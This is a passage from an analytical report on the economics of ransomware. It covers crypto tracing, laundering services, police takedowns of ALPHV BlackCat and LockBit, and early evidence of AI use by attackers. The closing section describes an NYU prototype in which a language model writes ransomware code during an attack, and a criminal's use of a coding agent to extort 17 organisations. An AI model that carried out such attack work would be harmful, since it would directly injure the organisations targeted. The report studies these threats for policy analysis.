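The team checked the results against labels from a second tracing firm. Of the 1,013 addresses, 94% had sent some money to services the firm considered high-risk, and only eight had sent most of their money to low-risk ones. This agreement is reassuring, but some of it was inevitable because the search had selected addresses linked to known ransomware.

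The method also relied on one negotiator's habits. Both clusters became inactive in 2023, soon after an earlier paper drew attention to them. The negotiator may have changed methods in response, although a trading desk that may have hosted the clusters also closed that year.

### Where the trail weakens

Mixers are meant to break the link between sender and recipient, but they often do it badly. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About Bitcoin Mixers* examined 21 public services and found that the ones users trusted most lacked more than half of the key security features academics had proposed. Investigators can sometimes match deposits to withdrawals by amount and timing. TRM Labs describes using such matches to trace about $7 million, stolen through a breach of the password manager LastPass, through a mixing wallet to the laundering service AudiA6 (*International Operation Dismantles EUR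 336 Million Ransomware Laundering Pipeline AudiA6*, 2026). These matches are inferences, and they are less certain when many users mix similar amounts at the same time.

Criminals can also use a bridge, a service that moves value from one blockchain to another. Investigators then have to match a deposit on one ledger with a withdrawal on another. Criminals may also switch rapidly between cryptocurrencies, which is called chain-hopping. They sometimes end up in privacy coins such as Monero, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya describes as harder to investigate.

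Investigators can also lose the trail at a broker that doesn't vet its customers. Krebs reports that one payment processor registered in Canada served dozens of Russian exchanges and cybercrime sites. Dozens of currency dealers and exchanges also listed its Vancouver street address as their own, though none were physically there.

Despite these options, ransomware groups still want bitcoin. FinCEN counted 3,489 ransom payments in bitcoin from 2022 to 2024, and only 55 in Monero. Groups probably prefer bitcoin because victims can get it quickly. Negotiators buy it from exchanges or from trading desks that handle large orders. A group that insisted on a currency its victims struggled to buy would risk losing payments, and it can convert the bitcoin afterwards.

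Exchanges use tracing software to check whether deposits come from crime, and criminals have found ways to check their coins before depositing them. Krebs on Security (2021) describes a service called Antinalysis that showed launderers how such software would rate their coins. It charged about $3 per lookup, with a $30 minimum purchase. Launderers evidently worried about the exchanges' checks, but $30 is trivial next to a $400,000 ransom.

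### The Colonial Pipeline recovery

The best-known recovery followed the DarkSide group's attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline operator, in May 2021. On 8 May, Colonial paid about 75 bitcoins, then worth $4.4 million. An analysis by the tracing company Elliptic, republished by the investor Paladin Capital Group (2021), found that 63.75 of them (85%) went to the affiliate and the rest to DarkSide's core group.

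FBI agents followed the affiliate's share through several transfers to an address whose private key the FBI held. On 7 June the US Department of Justice announced the seizure of 63.7 bitcoins, worth about $2.3 million. That was 85% of the bitcoins Colonial had paid but only 52% of their dollar value at the time of payment, because the price of bitcoin had fallen by more than a third within a month.

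The affiliate lost almost everything, but the authorities had not seized the core group's share. According to Crowdfund Insider's *CipherTrace Shares Report on Blockchain Analysis*, the core group had combined that share with other ransoms, including one from the chemical distributor Brenntag, and the resulting 107.8 bitcoins had not moved since 13 May.

The FBI located the coins by tracing them, but it needed the private key to take them. Vice reported that the court papers did not explain how the FBI got the key, though the warrant suggested that agents might have obtained it from a company in California. CipherTrace, another tracing company, noted that police more often recover cryptocurrency through an exchange. Without knowing where the key came from, outsiders can't tell how often police could repeat the operation.

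Fast reporting probably helped too. The Department of Justice thanked Colonial for notifying the FBI quickly, and it credited a victim's rapid reporting when it recovered ransoms that North Korean hackers had taken from health care providers in Kansas and Colorado. These cases support short reporting deadlines, even when the victim has already paid.

### How much ransom money police recover

There seems to be no official total for recovered ransoms, so any estimate has to start from individual announcements. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Seizes and Forfeits Approximately $500,000 from North Korean Ransomware Actors* covers the health care case. Its *Justice Department Announces Seizure of Over $2.8 Million in Cryptocurrency* covers a wallet controlled by Ianis Antropenko, whom prosecutors have charged with computer fraud and money laundering. These two seizures and the Colonial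 money add up to about $5.6 million.

Chainalysis's totals for 2021 to 2025 add up to about $4.5 billion, so the three seizures equal roughly 0.1% of ransoms. The true share must be higher, because these are only examples and exclude seizures by other countries' police. But even if the total seized were ten times as large, it would be little more than 1% of ransoms. In the base case of the profit equation, an extra 1% loss lowers the expected profit from the larger victim by $120, from $7,000 to $6,880.

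Spread over all attacks, recoveries are too small to have much effect on whether ransomware is profitable. They matter more to individual victims, such as the two health care providers that were due to get their money back, and could also matter to an individual affiliate, as the Colonial case shows.

### Garantex and its successor

Sanctions on an exchange could hurt many criminals at once by cutting off a place where they all cash out. The US Treasury first sanctioned a cryptocurrency exchange, SUEX, in September 2021. The later case of Garantex, a Russian exchange, provides better evidence of how customers respond.

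The Treasury sanctioned Garantex in April 2022, according to Arete's *US Sanctions Grinex Crypto Exchange*, but the exchange kept operating until authorities dismantled it in March 2025. Its replacement, Grinex, appeared almost immediately. Global Ledger's *Grinex*, published on 13 March 2025, found that Garantex had moved its funds to Grinex and was transferring customers' balances there. Grinex had already received more than $29 million.

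The United States sanctioned Grinex in August 2025. Sypalo (2026), in *Grinex Processed $16.54B Before Suspension*, reports that its monthly volume then fell by only about 12.8%. Grinex handled $9.25 billion after the sanctions, more than half of its total volume. Centralised exchanges, which hold customers' coins for them, accounted for nearly 30% of that total, so the sanctions had not isolated Grinex.

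Grinex stopped operating on 16 April 2026 because of a hack in which it reported losing more than $13 million. By then, governments had begun to target the network around it. PISM's *Countering the use of crypto-assets to circumvent sanctions against Russia* lists American, European and British measures against A7A5 (the rouble-linked cryptocurrency that Grinex traded), its issuer and several other exchanges. Sanctioning a whole network may make it harder to escape by opening a new exchange, but these measures are too recent, and too close in time to the hack, for anyone to separate their effects from the hack's.

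Most of this money had nothing to do with ransomware. Grinex handled more in an average month than all ransomware groups together earn in a year, and The Moscow Times (2026) describes A7A5 as a way to make cross-border payments despite sanctions on Russia. Ransomware groups could therefore have left Grinex, or moved to it in large numbers, without noticeably changing its total volume. The Garantex case shows that an exchange can replace itself within weeks, but not how much the move harmed extortionists.

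### The AudiA6 laundering network

AudiA6 was closer to the ransomware trade. Customers sent it cryptocurrency and got "cleaned" coins back within about an hour, for a commission of 3% to 10%, according to Eurojust's *Cryptocurrency money laundering site shut down thanks to coordinated investigation* (2026). The operators passed money through thousands of exchange accounts opened with stolen or purchased identities, and investigators found more than 6,000 sets of identity records for them. An exchange may therefore check every customer's identity documents and still not know who controls the money.

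The takedown grew out of an arrest in Poland in September 2025. The Hacker News (2026) reports that police examined the suspect's devices and identified other people linked to the service. US agents had also been sending the operators money in undercover transactions since December 2022. On 10 June 2026 police in Georgia arrested two alleged administrators, and the wider operation seized more than 30 servers.

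Europol put the amount laundered at €336 million, or about $389 million. That is close to total customer deposits, and investigators have linked only part of it to crime. The IRS's *Two charged in connection with cryptocurrency money laundering service* (2026) says $19.2 million, about 5% of the total, came directly from known illicit sources, and more came indirectly. TRM Labs traced $63 million to 20 ransomware groups. ALPHV BlackCat sent the most, at $9.1 million, followed by Qilin at $7.1 million and LockBit at $4.4 million.

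If TRM Labs' figure is about right, AudiA6 handled between 1% and 2% of the ransoms paid from 2021 to 2025. In that case, closing it would have reduced the industry's income only slightly, even if none of its customers had found another launderer.

The authorities froze or seized cryptocurrency worth about €778,000, as well as more than 80 vehicles and several properties. At a commission of 3% to 10% of deposits, the operators would have earned $12 million to $39 million, so the cryptocurrency was worth only a small part of their earnings.

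There seem to be no public figures yet on where AudiA6's customers went. TRM Labs published its data on the day Europol announced the takedown, too early to show any effect.

### Where the money went instead

TRM Labs' longer record does show criminals changing routes. Ransomware groups sent $152 million to mixers in 2021 but only $48 million in 2024. Chainalysis's total for ransom payments fell by only about 9% over the same period, so lower payments can't explain most of the decline in mixing. A plausible cause is action against mixers, such as the police shutdown of ChipMixer, a large one, in March 2023.

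Some of the mixers' business moved to bridges, which received $100 million from ransomware groups in 2025, more than double the 2021 amount. TRM Labs thinks bridges probably replaced the mixers, but its figures show only that the amount bridges received rose by at least $50 million, about half of what mixers lost. Bridges are also harder to shut down than mixers because they have many legitimate users.

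Between 600 and 760 services receive ransomware money each year, and most of them handle very little. The five largest took 42% of the total in 2023, when police disrupted several of them, and 51% in 2025. Investigators can still concentrate on a few large targets, but the recovery in the top five's share within two years suggests that criminals had settled on replacements.

TRM Labs sells tracing tools, and some of its claims go beyond its data. A headline on its AudiA6 report puts the five largest services above 50% every year, although its figure for 2023 is 42%. The report also says AudiA6 processed the whole €336 million for ransomware gangs. It presents the company's 2025 analysis as having identified AudiA6 before the police operation, but the security company Intel 471 had published AudiA6's fees in 2021, and US agents had been dealing with its operators for three years.

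Chainalysis has a similar interest. It congratulated its "customers and partners" on the AudiA6 takedown, according to Live Bitcoin News. This doesn't make either company's figures wrong, but as Cable and colleagues point out, tracing firms don't publish the addresses behind their totals, so outsiders can't check them. Outsiders can check academic datasets, but the one Cable and colleagues assembled has few payments after 2022 and measures ransoms, not the cost of laundering them.

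### Did laundering get more expensive?

When police close one route for laundering ransoms, criminals are worse off only if the route they switch to is more expensive, slower or riskier. Criminals who moved from a mixer charging 5% to a bridge charging 1%, for example, would keep more of each ransom.

Published fees are scarce. Intel 471 reported that AudiA6 charged between 3% and 5.5% in 2021, and Eurojust reported a range of 3% to 10% in 2026. The top rate may have risen as police closed AudiA6's competitors, but an advertisement cited in the US complaint offered a fee of up to 5%. The higher rate could also have applied only to particularly risky coins. These prices all date from before the takedown, so they can't show its effect.

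In the base case, a rise from 5.5% to 10% would cost the attackers $540 per attempt on the larger victim. That is more than they are likely to lose to police recoveries, but small compared with an expected profit of $7,000.

The base case assumes that criminals lose 25% of each ransom after payment. That may be too high, because a 10% laundering fee and a 1% chance of seizure would together take only about 11%, unless criminals pay several launderers in turn or get poor exchange rates. With an 11% loss, the expected profit from the larger victim would be $8,680, and attacks would break even at a ransom of about $75,000 instead of $89,000.

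| Victim would pay | Share of the ransom that must be lost before attacks stop being profitable |
|---|---|
| $400,000 | 83% |
| $200,000 | 67% |
| $100,000 | 33% |

The highest fee reported for AudiA6, 10%, is well below all of these levels. Higher cash-out costs could still matter for small ransoms near the break-even point and for groups without a trusted launderer. A good test would compare what the same groups paid in fees and lost to frozen accounts before and after a service closed. The servers police seized from AudiA6 may contain the data from before its closure.

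### Identifying the people behind the wallets

Tracing could have a larger effect by raising F. If an attacker faced a one-in-a-thousand chance of a punishment they would pay $1 million to avoid, doubling that chance would raise F by $1,000 per attempt. For an attack on the larger victim, laundering costs would have to rise by more than eight percentage points to reduce the attacker's expected profit by as much.

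The ledger is also permanent, so criminals risk being identified long after they have spent a ransom. A criminal who made no mistakes in 2022 can still be exposed when police seize a launderer's records in 2026, or when someone finds a better way to trace payments through a mixer.

Tracing can also reveal connections between groups. Cable and colleagues measured how much money from different groups ended up in the same places, and found large overlaps among Conti, Ryuk, Black Basta, Royal and Akira. This matches earlier reports that members of Conti had moved to new brands. But two groups may share destinations only because they used the same affiliate or launderer, so investigators need other evidence before they can name anyone.

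In the AudiA6 case, that evidence came from seized devices and undercover agents, and the two suspects were living in a country whose police were willing to arrest them. No published data show how many ransomware arrests began with a traced payment, or how many suspects investigators have identified but cannot reach. Criminals who stay in Russia may lose little more than the freedom to travel if they are identified.

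## Takedowns of gangs and shared infrastructure

Police who can't arrest a ransomware group's leaders can still attack the servers and reputation the group depends on. The Record reports that Britain's National Crime Agency counts an operation as a disruption if it leaves criminals "unable to operate at usual levels of activity", and that police don't generally expect arrests to follow.

A takedown can reduce profit by interrupting criminals' work. Until a group has rebuilt its servers, its affiliates can't make new copies of its software or negotiate through its website. A crew that makes ten attempts a month at an expected profit of $7,000 each loses $70,000 if it stops for a month. An interruption reduces profit most when attackers have more victims than they have time to pursue, as LockBit's affiliates apparently did. Max Smeets, who studied data seized from the group, found that affiliates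 rarely searched stolen files for compromising material because they were more interested in the next victim, according to Computer Weekly's *Streisand effect*.

A takedown can also destroy trust. Victims pay because they believe the group will provide a working key or delete the stolen files. Affiliates need to trust the core group to supply the key, pay their share and keep their identities secret. If distrust lowered the payment rate from 15% to 12%, the expected profit from the larger victim in the base case would fall from $7,000 to $5,200. Proof that one group lied may make victims doubt other groups too, so a takedown could also reduce the profits of groups whose servers police never disrupted.

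Finally, seized records can help police identify and arrest people, which raises F, the expected cost of punishment.

### ALPHV BlackCat

On 19 December 2023 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had seized several ALPHV BlackCat websites. Investigators had spent months inside the group's network and used confidential informants, according to SecurityWeek. The FBI had also built a decryption tool, which it and its foreign partners offered to more than 500 victims.

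The Justice Department said the tool saved victims from about $68 million in ransom demands. The group's loss was probably much smaller, because many victims never pay and others negotiate a discount. If victims would have paid half the opening price on a quarter of those demands, the group lost about $8.5 million. By comparison, FinCEN links the group to $395 million in payments over three years.

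After an FBI takedown, a ransomware group retook its site and issued new threats (The Verge, *Ransomware gang ‘unseizes’ its site and issues new threats after FBI takedown*, 2023). The group could do this because it and the FBI both had the site's private key. The site ran on Tor, a network that hides a server's location, and anyone who holds a Tor site's private key can point its address at a new server.

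ALPHV BlackCat also told affiliates they could now attack hospitals and would keep 90% of every ransom. In the base case, raising the affiliate's share from 80% to 90% cuts the core group's income from an attempt on the larger victim from $1,800 to $900. The offer suggests the group expected affiliates to leave.

In February 2024 an affiliate of the ransomware gang ALPHV BlackCat attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the United States. Its owner, UnitedHealth, paid a $22 million ransom. The gang shut down in early March, and a person claiming to be the affiliate complained on a criminal forum that the core group had kept all the money.

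The takedown may have encouraged this theft. A group that expects to stay in business has a reason to pay its affiliates, because it needs them for future attacks. That reason weakens once police have been inside its network. But the leaders might have been tempted by $22 million anyway. The group's last months included one of the most damaging attacks on American health care, so even if a takedown eventually ends a group, the group can do serious harm first.

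### LockBit

Two months after the ALPHV BlackCat seizure, an operation led by Britain took over LockBit. The National Crime Agency's *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group* lists what police obtained on 20 February 2024:

- the system that affiliates used to build and run attacks, along with its source code
- the leak site
- the servers behind LockBit's data-theft tool, and 28 more belonging to affiliates
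- more than 1,000 decryption keys, a number that later passed 2,500

Police also froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and arrested two people in Poland and Ukraine. They then used LockBit's leak site to publish information about the group every day for a week.

In May the British, American and Australian governments named a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, as the group's leader and sanctioned him. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* describes what investigators had learned from the group's records. LockBit did not routinely delete stolen data after victims paid. Some victims paid for decryption tools that didn't work and got no help from the affiliate or the core group. LockBit apologised for an attack on a children's hospital in December 2022 and said it had expelled the affiliate responsible, but that person stayed in the programme, built 127 more attacks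 and received several ransoms.

The records also gave people a reason not to become affiliates. Of 194 affiliates, 114 had paid thousands to join but appear never to have received a ransom.

LockBit relaunched within days, according to GI-TOC, which researches organised crime. Its new leak site exaggerated its activity by listing old victims and claiming attacks carried out with other groups' software. Trend Micro points out that criminal forums had banned Khoroshev's account, so he couldn't easily reassure affiliates there. By May, active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69, and monthly attacks in the UK were down 73%. These figures come from the agency that ran the operation and cover less than three months.

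The added risk of arrest was probably small for most affiliates. LockBit's system had produced more than 7,000 attacks since June 2022. If each followed a successful break-in, and one attempt in five succeeds as in the base case, affiliates had made about 35,000 attempts. When the operation became public, police had recently arrested two people, and two others charged in the United States were in custody. If each of the four would have paid $1 million to avoid punishment, F was about $115 per attempt. Europol announced four more arrests later in 2024, which would double F to about a tenth of the cost of an attempt.

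### What LockBit's later records show

LockBit launched LockBit 4.0 in December 2024. In May 2025, an unknown intruder published the database behind its affiliate website, which covered just over four months. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) found 75 user accounts in the database, 62 of which LockBit had labelled "newbie". At least seven usernames resembled those of affiliates from before the takedown. The joining fee had fallen to $777, and the database stored everyone's passwords in readable form.

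Nineteen bitcoin addresses in the database's negotiation records had received a total of 6.77 bitcoins, worth roughly $600,000 at the time. In *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, Gray, Manatova and colleagues found about $2.5 million in payments in the same leak, from 18 of 118 confirmed victims. Most of the difference comes from a single ransom of about $2 million, which they traced through the commission because the leaked conversation broke off before payment. The other 17 payments averaged roughly $27,000. In the base case, attacks with ransoms that small lose money unless about half of the victims pay.

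Gray and colleagues conclude that LockBit's success rate fell from 54% to 11.5%, but these percentages seem to measure different things. The 54% matches the share of affiliates who ever received a ransom after building an attack (80 of 148), while the 11.5% matches the share of attacks built against companies that ended in payment (18 of 156). Counting affiliates in both periods gives a fairer comparison.

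| | June 2022 to February 2024 | December 2024 to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliate accounts | 194 | 75 |
| Built an attack | 148 | 54 |
| Negotiated with a victim | 119 | 35 |
| Received a ransom | 80 | 18 at most |
| Share of attack builders who were paid | 54% | 33% at most |

The later affiliates also had much less time to succeed, so we can't tell from this table how far the payment rate fell. The number of negotiations is more informative, and it dropped by roughly 80%, from about 100 a month to 19. TechTarget's *Chainalysis records 35% decrease in ransom payments in 2024* (2025) reports a similar fall of 79% in LockBit's income in the second half of 2024.

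LockBit's administrator insisted that the hacked website was a minor part of the business, which is plausible because many of its users were beginners. But Gray and colleagues examined payments to a wider set of LockBit addresses and found a large decline after the takedown. LockBit therefore seems to have remained much weaker for more than a year, even though its website returned within days. The evidence doesn't show how much of the decline came from the lost servers, the damaged reputation or the sanctions on LockBit's leader.

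### Did these operations cause the fall in 2024?

FinCEN analysts wrote that incidents and payments fell "following" the two operations, but they did not test whether the operations caused the declines. Total payments fell by about $366 million while the number of incidents hardly changed, so the main thing to explain is why payments got smaller.

The two groups account for $648 million of the payments reported to FinCEN between 2022 and 2024. Their complete disappearance could explain the whole fall in payments if they earned more than $366 million of that total in 2023 and their affiliates earned nothing elsewhere. But the number of incidents barely changed, which suggests that other groups replaced most of the lost attacks.

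The groups that replaced them may have collected less per incident. Dividing FinCEN's totals by its incident counts gives a mean payment of about $917,000 for ALPHV BlackCat and LockBit combined, and $322,000 for Akira. If 300 incidents a year moved from the first two groups to groups like Akira, payments would fall by about $180 million, half the actual decline, with no change in the number of incidents. In that case the takedowns would have reduced R, the mean payment, by breaking up the groups that were best at extorting large organisations.

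Losing a few very large payments would produce a similar pattern. If 20 fewer victims had paid $10 million each, total payments would have dropped by $200 million and the number of incidents by little more than 1%. Large companies may have become better at restoring their systems or negotiating, or 2023 may have been an unusual year.

The timing of the fall in payments also complicates the case for the takedowns. Chainalysis found that payments in the first half of 2024 were on course to beat the 2023 record, even though police had acted against both groups by late February. Payments fell only in the second half of the year. Two payments early in 2024, $22 million from UnitedHealth and $75 million to the Dark Angels group, may have hidden an earlier decline. Some affiliates would also have been finishing extortions they had started before the takedowns.

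Jacqueline Burns Koven of Chainalysis told TechTarget that better-prepared victims and refusals to pay had contributed to the fall, along with police action. She also said that police action and the break-up of large groups had pushed criminals towards smaller organisations. The takedowns therefore probably explain some of the fall, but the available data can't show how much. A better test would follow individual affiliates' wallets and compare the later earnings of those who had worked for the two groups with those of affiliates who had worked for others.

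### Seventeen interventions against active groups

In *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues examined a longer record of 12,250 victims listed by 134 groups up to March 2024. They searched for arrests, sanctions, cryptocurrency seizures, releases of decryption tools, and takedowns of leak sites. Many of these came after the group had closed. In the 17 cases where the group was still active, eight groups continued, seven stopped and two returned under a new name. Groups stopped most often after police took down their leak sites. Nine of the 13 police officers, prosecutors and security experts interviewed had expected such takedowns to be symbolic.

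Groups that continued usually listed fewer victims than before, and the researchers conclude that little crime was displaced. Their data can't support a strong version of that claim, because a leak site shows what happens to a brand but not where its affiliates go. They also have no estimate of how many groups would have closed anyway. The average ransomware strain in 2022 lasted only 70 days, according to a figure they cite. Their LockBit data end two weeks after the takedown.

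### The takedown of DDoS-for-hire services

Better evidence comes from another crime, the distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which criminals overwhelm a website or internet connection with traffic. Customers can order these attacks from websites known as booters for around $20 a month. Many customers are young people trying to disconnect opponents from online games.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines two waves of police seizures aimed at booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks. On 14 December 2022 police seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating, and arrested seven people. In May 2023 they seized 13 more, belonging to 11 booters, nine of which they had already targeted in the first wave. British police also ran fake booters that warned people who signed up.

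The researchers used two years of data to estimate how many attacks would have occurred each week without the seizures, allowing for trends and seasons. They did this separately for four data sources. Two are networks of decoy servers that attackers try to misuse. The third is alerts from customers of Netscout, a network security company, and the fourth is the attack counts that booters publish to attract business.

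| Source | Weekly attacks before the first wave | Low point afterwards | Change estimated by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoy servers | 45,000 | 25,000 | −39% |
| AmpPot decoy servers | 80,000 | 40,000 | −43% |
| Netscout, attack types typical of booters | 100,000 | 70,000 | −16% |
| Booters' own counts | 55 million | 45 million | −13% |

The last column converts the study's regression coefficients into percentages. Vu and colleagues put the overall fall at 20–40%. All four estimates for the first wave are statistically significant, and Netscout's data show no significant change in the types of attack that booters use less. This makes it more likely that the seizures caused the fall. But because attacks often drop around Christmas, and two of the four sources also show a significant dip in December 2021, when there was no takedown, the estimates are best read as upper limits.

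The effect lasted six weeks at most, and a 30% reduction for six weeks prevents about 3.5% of a year's attacks. The second wave had no significant effect in any of the four sources.

The takedowns hurt the booters more than the attack counts suggest. After the first wave, 23 of the 48 never returned. The other 25 did, half of them within 19 hours, but their new addresses drew 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones. Some operators quit, and one offered a booter's source code for sale. But two major booters, which accounted for more than half of self-reported attacks, survived both waves, and new services appeared. At least a quarter of visitors to the seized sites tried more than one, which means many customers already knew of other booters.

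All 11 booters seized in the second wave returned. Their operators had become quicker at setting up new addresses, and the least committed had probably already left. The second wave was also much smaller, so the comparison doesn't prove that repeated takedowns stop working. But it does count against Meurs and colleagues' recommendation that police prefer frequent small interventions to a single large one.

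### How far the result carries over to ransomware

Ransomware affiliates have more skill than most booter customers and more money at stake, so they have a stronger reason to find another supplier. They can also take unfinished negotiations with them. Castaño and colleagues read one conversation in which a RansomHub victim was confused to find itself negotiating with LockBit. The affiliate explained that he had changed groups and taken the victim's data with him. On this evidence, the number of ransomware attacks could recover after a takedown at least as fast as the number of DDoS attacks did.

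Trust matters far more in ransomware than in booter services, so takedowns could affect income for longer. A booter customer risks $20 and learns within minutes whether the attack worked. A ransomware victim may have to send hundreds of thousands of dollars before receiving anything, and an affiliate may work for weeks on an attack that is worthless if the core group withholds the key. LockBit's long decline is consistent with this explanation. Booters that came back also had few visitors, but their customers could get much the same service from a provider they didn't know.

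The booter market kept its two major services after the takedowns, whereas ALPHV BlackCat closed within three months and LockBit shrank to a fraction of its former size.

Researchers have no equivalent of the decoy servers for tracking ransomware. They rely on leak sites, which criminals control, or on payments, which may come weeks after the attack. A six-week dip in attacks could easily go unnoticed in annual totals. The DDoS study is therefore good evidence that criminals can replace lost services within weeks, but weak evidence about how long a ransomware group's income takes to recover.

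### Loaders, stolen passwords and hosting

Police can also target suppliers that many ransomware groups share. This should raise c, the cost of an attempt, across the industry, and affiliates can't avoid the increase by changing brands.

Operation Endgame, coordinated by Europol, targeted loaders, the programs that install other malware on a victim's computer. In May 2024 police took down more than 100 servers, seized over 2,000 web addresses and arrested four people. A year later they took down about 300 more servers. Two of the loaders targeted in 2024, Bumblebee and Trickbot, were targeted again in 2025, so the first round had not disabled them permanently.

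The Lumma Stealer program copied saved passwords and other login data from infected computers. Its developers rented it to criminals, who could use the passwords themselves or sell them to access brokers. In May 2025 Microsoft, working with law enforcement, seized or blocked about 2,300 web addresses that Lumma depended on. Microsoft had found 394,000 infected Windows computers in the previous two months. Trend Micro reported that the number of accounts Lumma targeted was back to its usual level by July.

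Criminals also rent servers from bulletproof hosting companies, which ignore complaints about how customers use them. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on Zservers, a Russian host that had served LockBit affiliates. The United States sanctioned another Russian host, Aeza, in July. In November it sanctioned a British company that it said Aeza was using to move its operations out of reach of the earlier sanctions. Sanctions make it illegal for Western suppliers to do business with a host, but a host that can open a new company within months may lose little.

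There seems to be no study of these takedowns like the one on booters, and indirect evidence gives little sign that they caused a lasting shortage. Access to company networks has become much cheaper since 2023, whereas takedowns that cut its supply should have raised the price. In the second quarter of 2026, a year after the Lumma operation, Coveware saw more break-ins that used compromised credentials, partly, it said, because password-stealing programs kept supplying them. Prices might have fallen further and break-ins risen faster without the takedowns, but neither trend suggests that c went up.

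Even a successful operation of this kind would have a limited effect on attacks against rich victims. Doubling the price of access from $439 to $878 would reduce the expected profit from the larger victim in the base case by about 6%. The same increase would matter more for attacks that barely break even.

### Weaker crime or displaced crime?

Taking down the largest groups left the industry more fragmented. Check Point counted 85 active groups in the third quarter of 2025, a record at the time. In the second quarter of 2026, lone operators with no group brand accounted for 17% of Coveware's cases, the largest share. ShinyHunters, which specialises in data theft, had 12%, and no other group had more than 8%.

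*Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, by Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, separates an operation's effect on its target from its effect on the wider criminal market. LockBit's collapse is strong evidence of an effect on the target. It is harder to tell whether the market became weaker or merely reorganized.

Much of the activity moved to other groups. Intel 471's *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs* names several that became more active after the two takedowns, including RansomHub, Play, Medusa and Black Basta, and calls the migration of affiliates inevitable. FinCEN's incident count hardly changed, and the number of victims on leak sites later rose. Britain's National Crime Agency itself judged that the ransomware threat had "plateaued, but not decreased", according to Computer Weekly.

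Displaced criminals can still be worse off. Suppose an affiliate moves from a trusted brand to an unknown one, and the payment rate falls from 15% to 10%. The affiliate's expected profit from an attempt against the larger victim drops from $5,200 to $2,800, but the attack is still worth making. Income would fall across the industry while the number of attacks stayed the same, which is roughly what happened in 2024.

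Fragmentation may also keep victims' trust low. A lone operator has no reputation to protect and may never deal with the same negotiator again. In June 2026, according to Coveware, a new group called Icarus attacked the software company Klue and stole data belonging to many of its customers. Someone reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but a second criminal group also had the customers' names and samples of their data. Coveware links its record-low payment rate to victims' growing awareness that paying can go wrong in ways like this, especially with the newest data thieves.

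But attackers without a brand are harder to disrupt. Police in the LockBit operation used one system to identify 194 affiliates, obtain thousands of decryption keys and name the group's leader. A lone operator's server would lead them to only one person and a few victims. The fragmentation that follows takedowns can also reverse, because affiliates have good reasons to join any group known for collecting ransoms. Akira made $150 million in 2025, which shows that a large brand could still prosper after the takedowns.

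The evidence fits a combination of the two readings better than either alone. The takedowns crippled two leading groups and probably helped to reduce what criminals earned in 2024, but most of the attackers remained free to continue. Total payments then stayed about flat in 2025 while attacks probably increased, so the lower earnings did not make the organisations they targeted any safer.

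## What AI has changed for attackers so far

AI could help extortionists by making each attempt cheaper, making more attempts succeed, enabling attacks by people who previously lacked the skill, or putting more pressure on each victim. The evidence for these changes varies in strength. A laboratory result shows that something is possible under conditions the researchers chose, and a documented case shows that at least one criminal has done it. Only a trend measured across many attacks can show that it has become common.

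| Change | Effect on the profit equation | Strongest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper attempts | c falls | Laboratory result and documented cases; access prices have also fallen, but AI is only one possible cause |
| More successful attempts | s rises | Laboratory result; documented cases of AI-assisted break-ins |
| More attackers | More attempts | Documented cases |
| More pressure per victim | p or R rises | One well-documented case; payment rates have fallen |

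### Cheaper attempts

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025), a study from New York University, tested how much of an attack an AI model could carry out alone. The prototype contains plain-English instructions instead of finished malicious code, and a language model writes the code during the attack. In settings representing a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller, the model had to survey the machine, find the valuable files, attack them and write a ransom note. The team used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. The models produced working components and could complete the sequence without human help, for about $0.70 per run.

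That $0.70 covers only a small part of running an extortion business. Raz and colleagues assumed that the attacker was already inside the machine. Their figure excludes spreading to other machines, gaining higher privileges, evading security software, negotiating, handling payment and cashing out. Real attackers usually need some of these steps. Coveware saw attackers move between machines in 76% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026.

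In the base case of the profit equation, an attempt costs $2,000, including $439 for access if the affiliate buys it at the average price. If AI did everything else for $0.70, the attempt would cost about $440. The expected profit from the larger victim would rise from $7,000 to $8,560, and an attempt on the smaller victim would just break even. No experiment has found savings this large, but the example shows that access becomes the main cost once AI replaces most of the labour.

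The average price brokers charge for access fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to the cybercrime prevention firm Darkweb IQ. The Record reports that Chainalysis links the fall to AI and to the trade in stolen passwords. Darkweb IQ describes an "oversupply of cheap but operationally constrained inventory", meaning that much of what brokers now sell is of limited use.

Adding many poor listings can lower the average price of access even if good access costs as much as before. Suppose brokers offer ten good listings at $1,427 each, then add 30 poor ones at $110 each. The average falls to $439, but an affiliate who wants a good listing still pays $1,427.

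The timing also suggests that AI was not the main cause. Chapman's *Stay Ahead of Ransomware* gives an average of about $671 for 2025, so roughly three quarters of the fall had happened before the AI attack tools that worried governments in late 2026 were in wide use. By then, password-stealing programs such as Lumma were already supplying brokers with large numbers of logins.

Even so, cheaper access probably led to more attempts. Traced payments to brokers stayed at about $14 million a year, enough to buy about 9,800 listings at the 2023 price and 20,900 at the 2025 price. These counts are rough because brokers don't always get the price they advertise and investigators trace only some of the payments. Chapman cites a similar change in incidents handled by the security company Mandiant, where attackers got in through an earlier compromise, often by a broker, in 30% of cases, up from 15%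 a year before.

Criminals' own use of AI provides more direct evidence of how it affects the labour that attacks require. The August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report* from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, an AI system that can carry out long tasks by itself, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and use it to extort them. The agent did much of the work that a team would otherwise have done, including choosing which files to take.

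By late 2026 the UK's NCSC was describing lower costs as a general feature of AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed them to freely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. In some intrusions that used one such tool, attackers went from choosing a target to having privileged access in under three hours, according to a November FBI alert reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026). Three hours of mostly automated work is cheap, but the fastest intrusions don't show what a typical one costs, and no agency has estimated c in dollars.

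### More successful attempts

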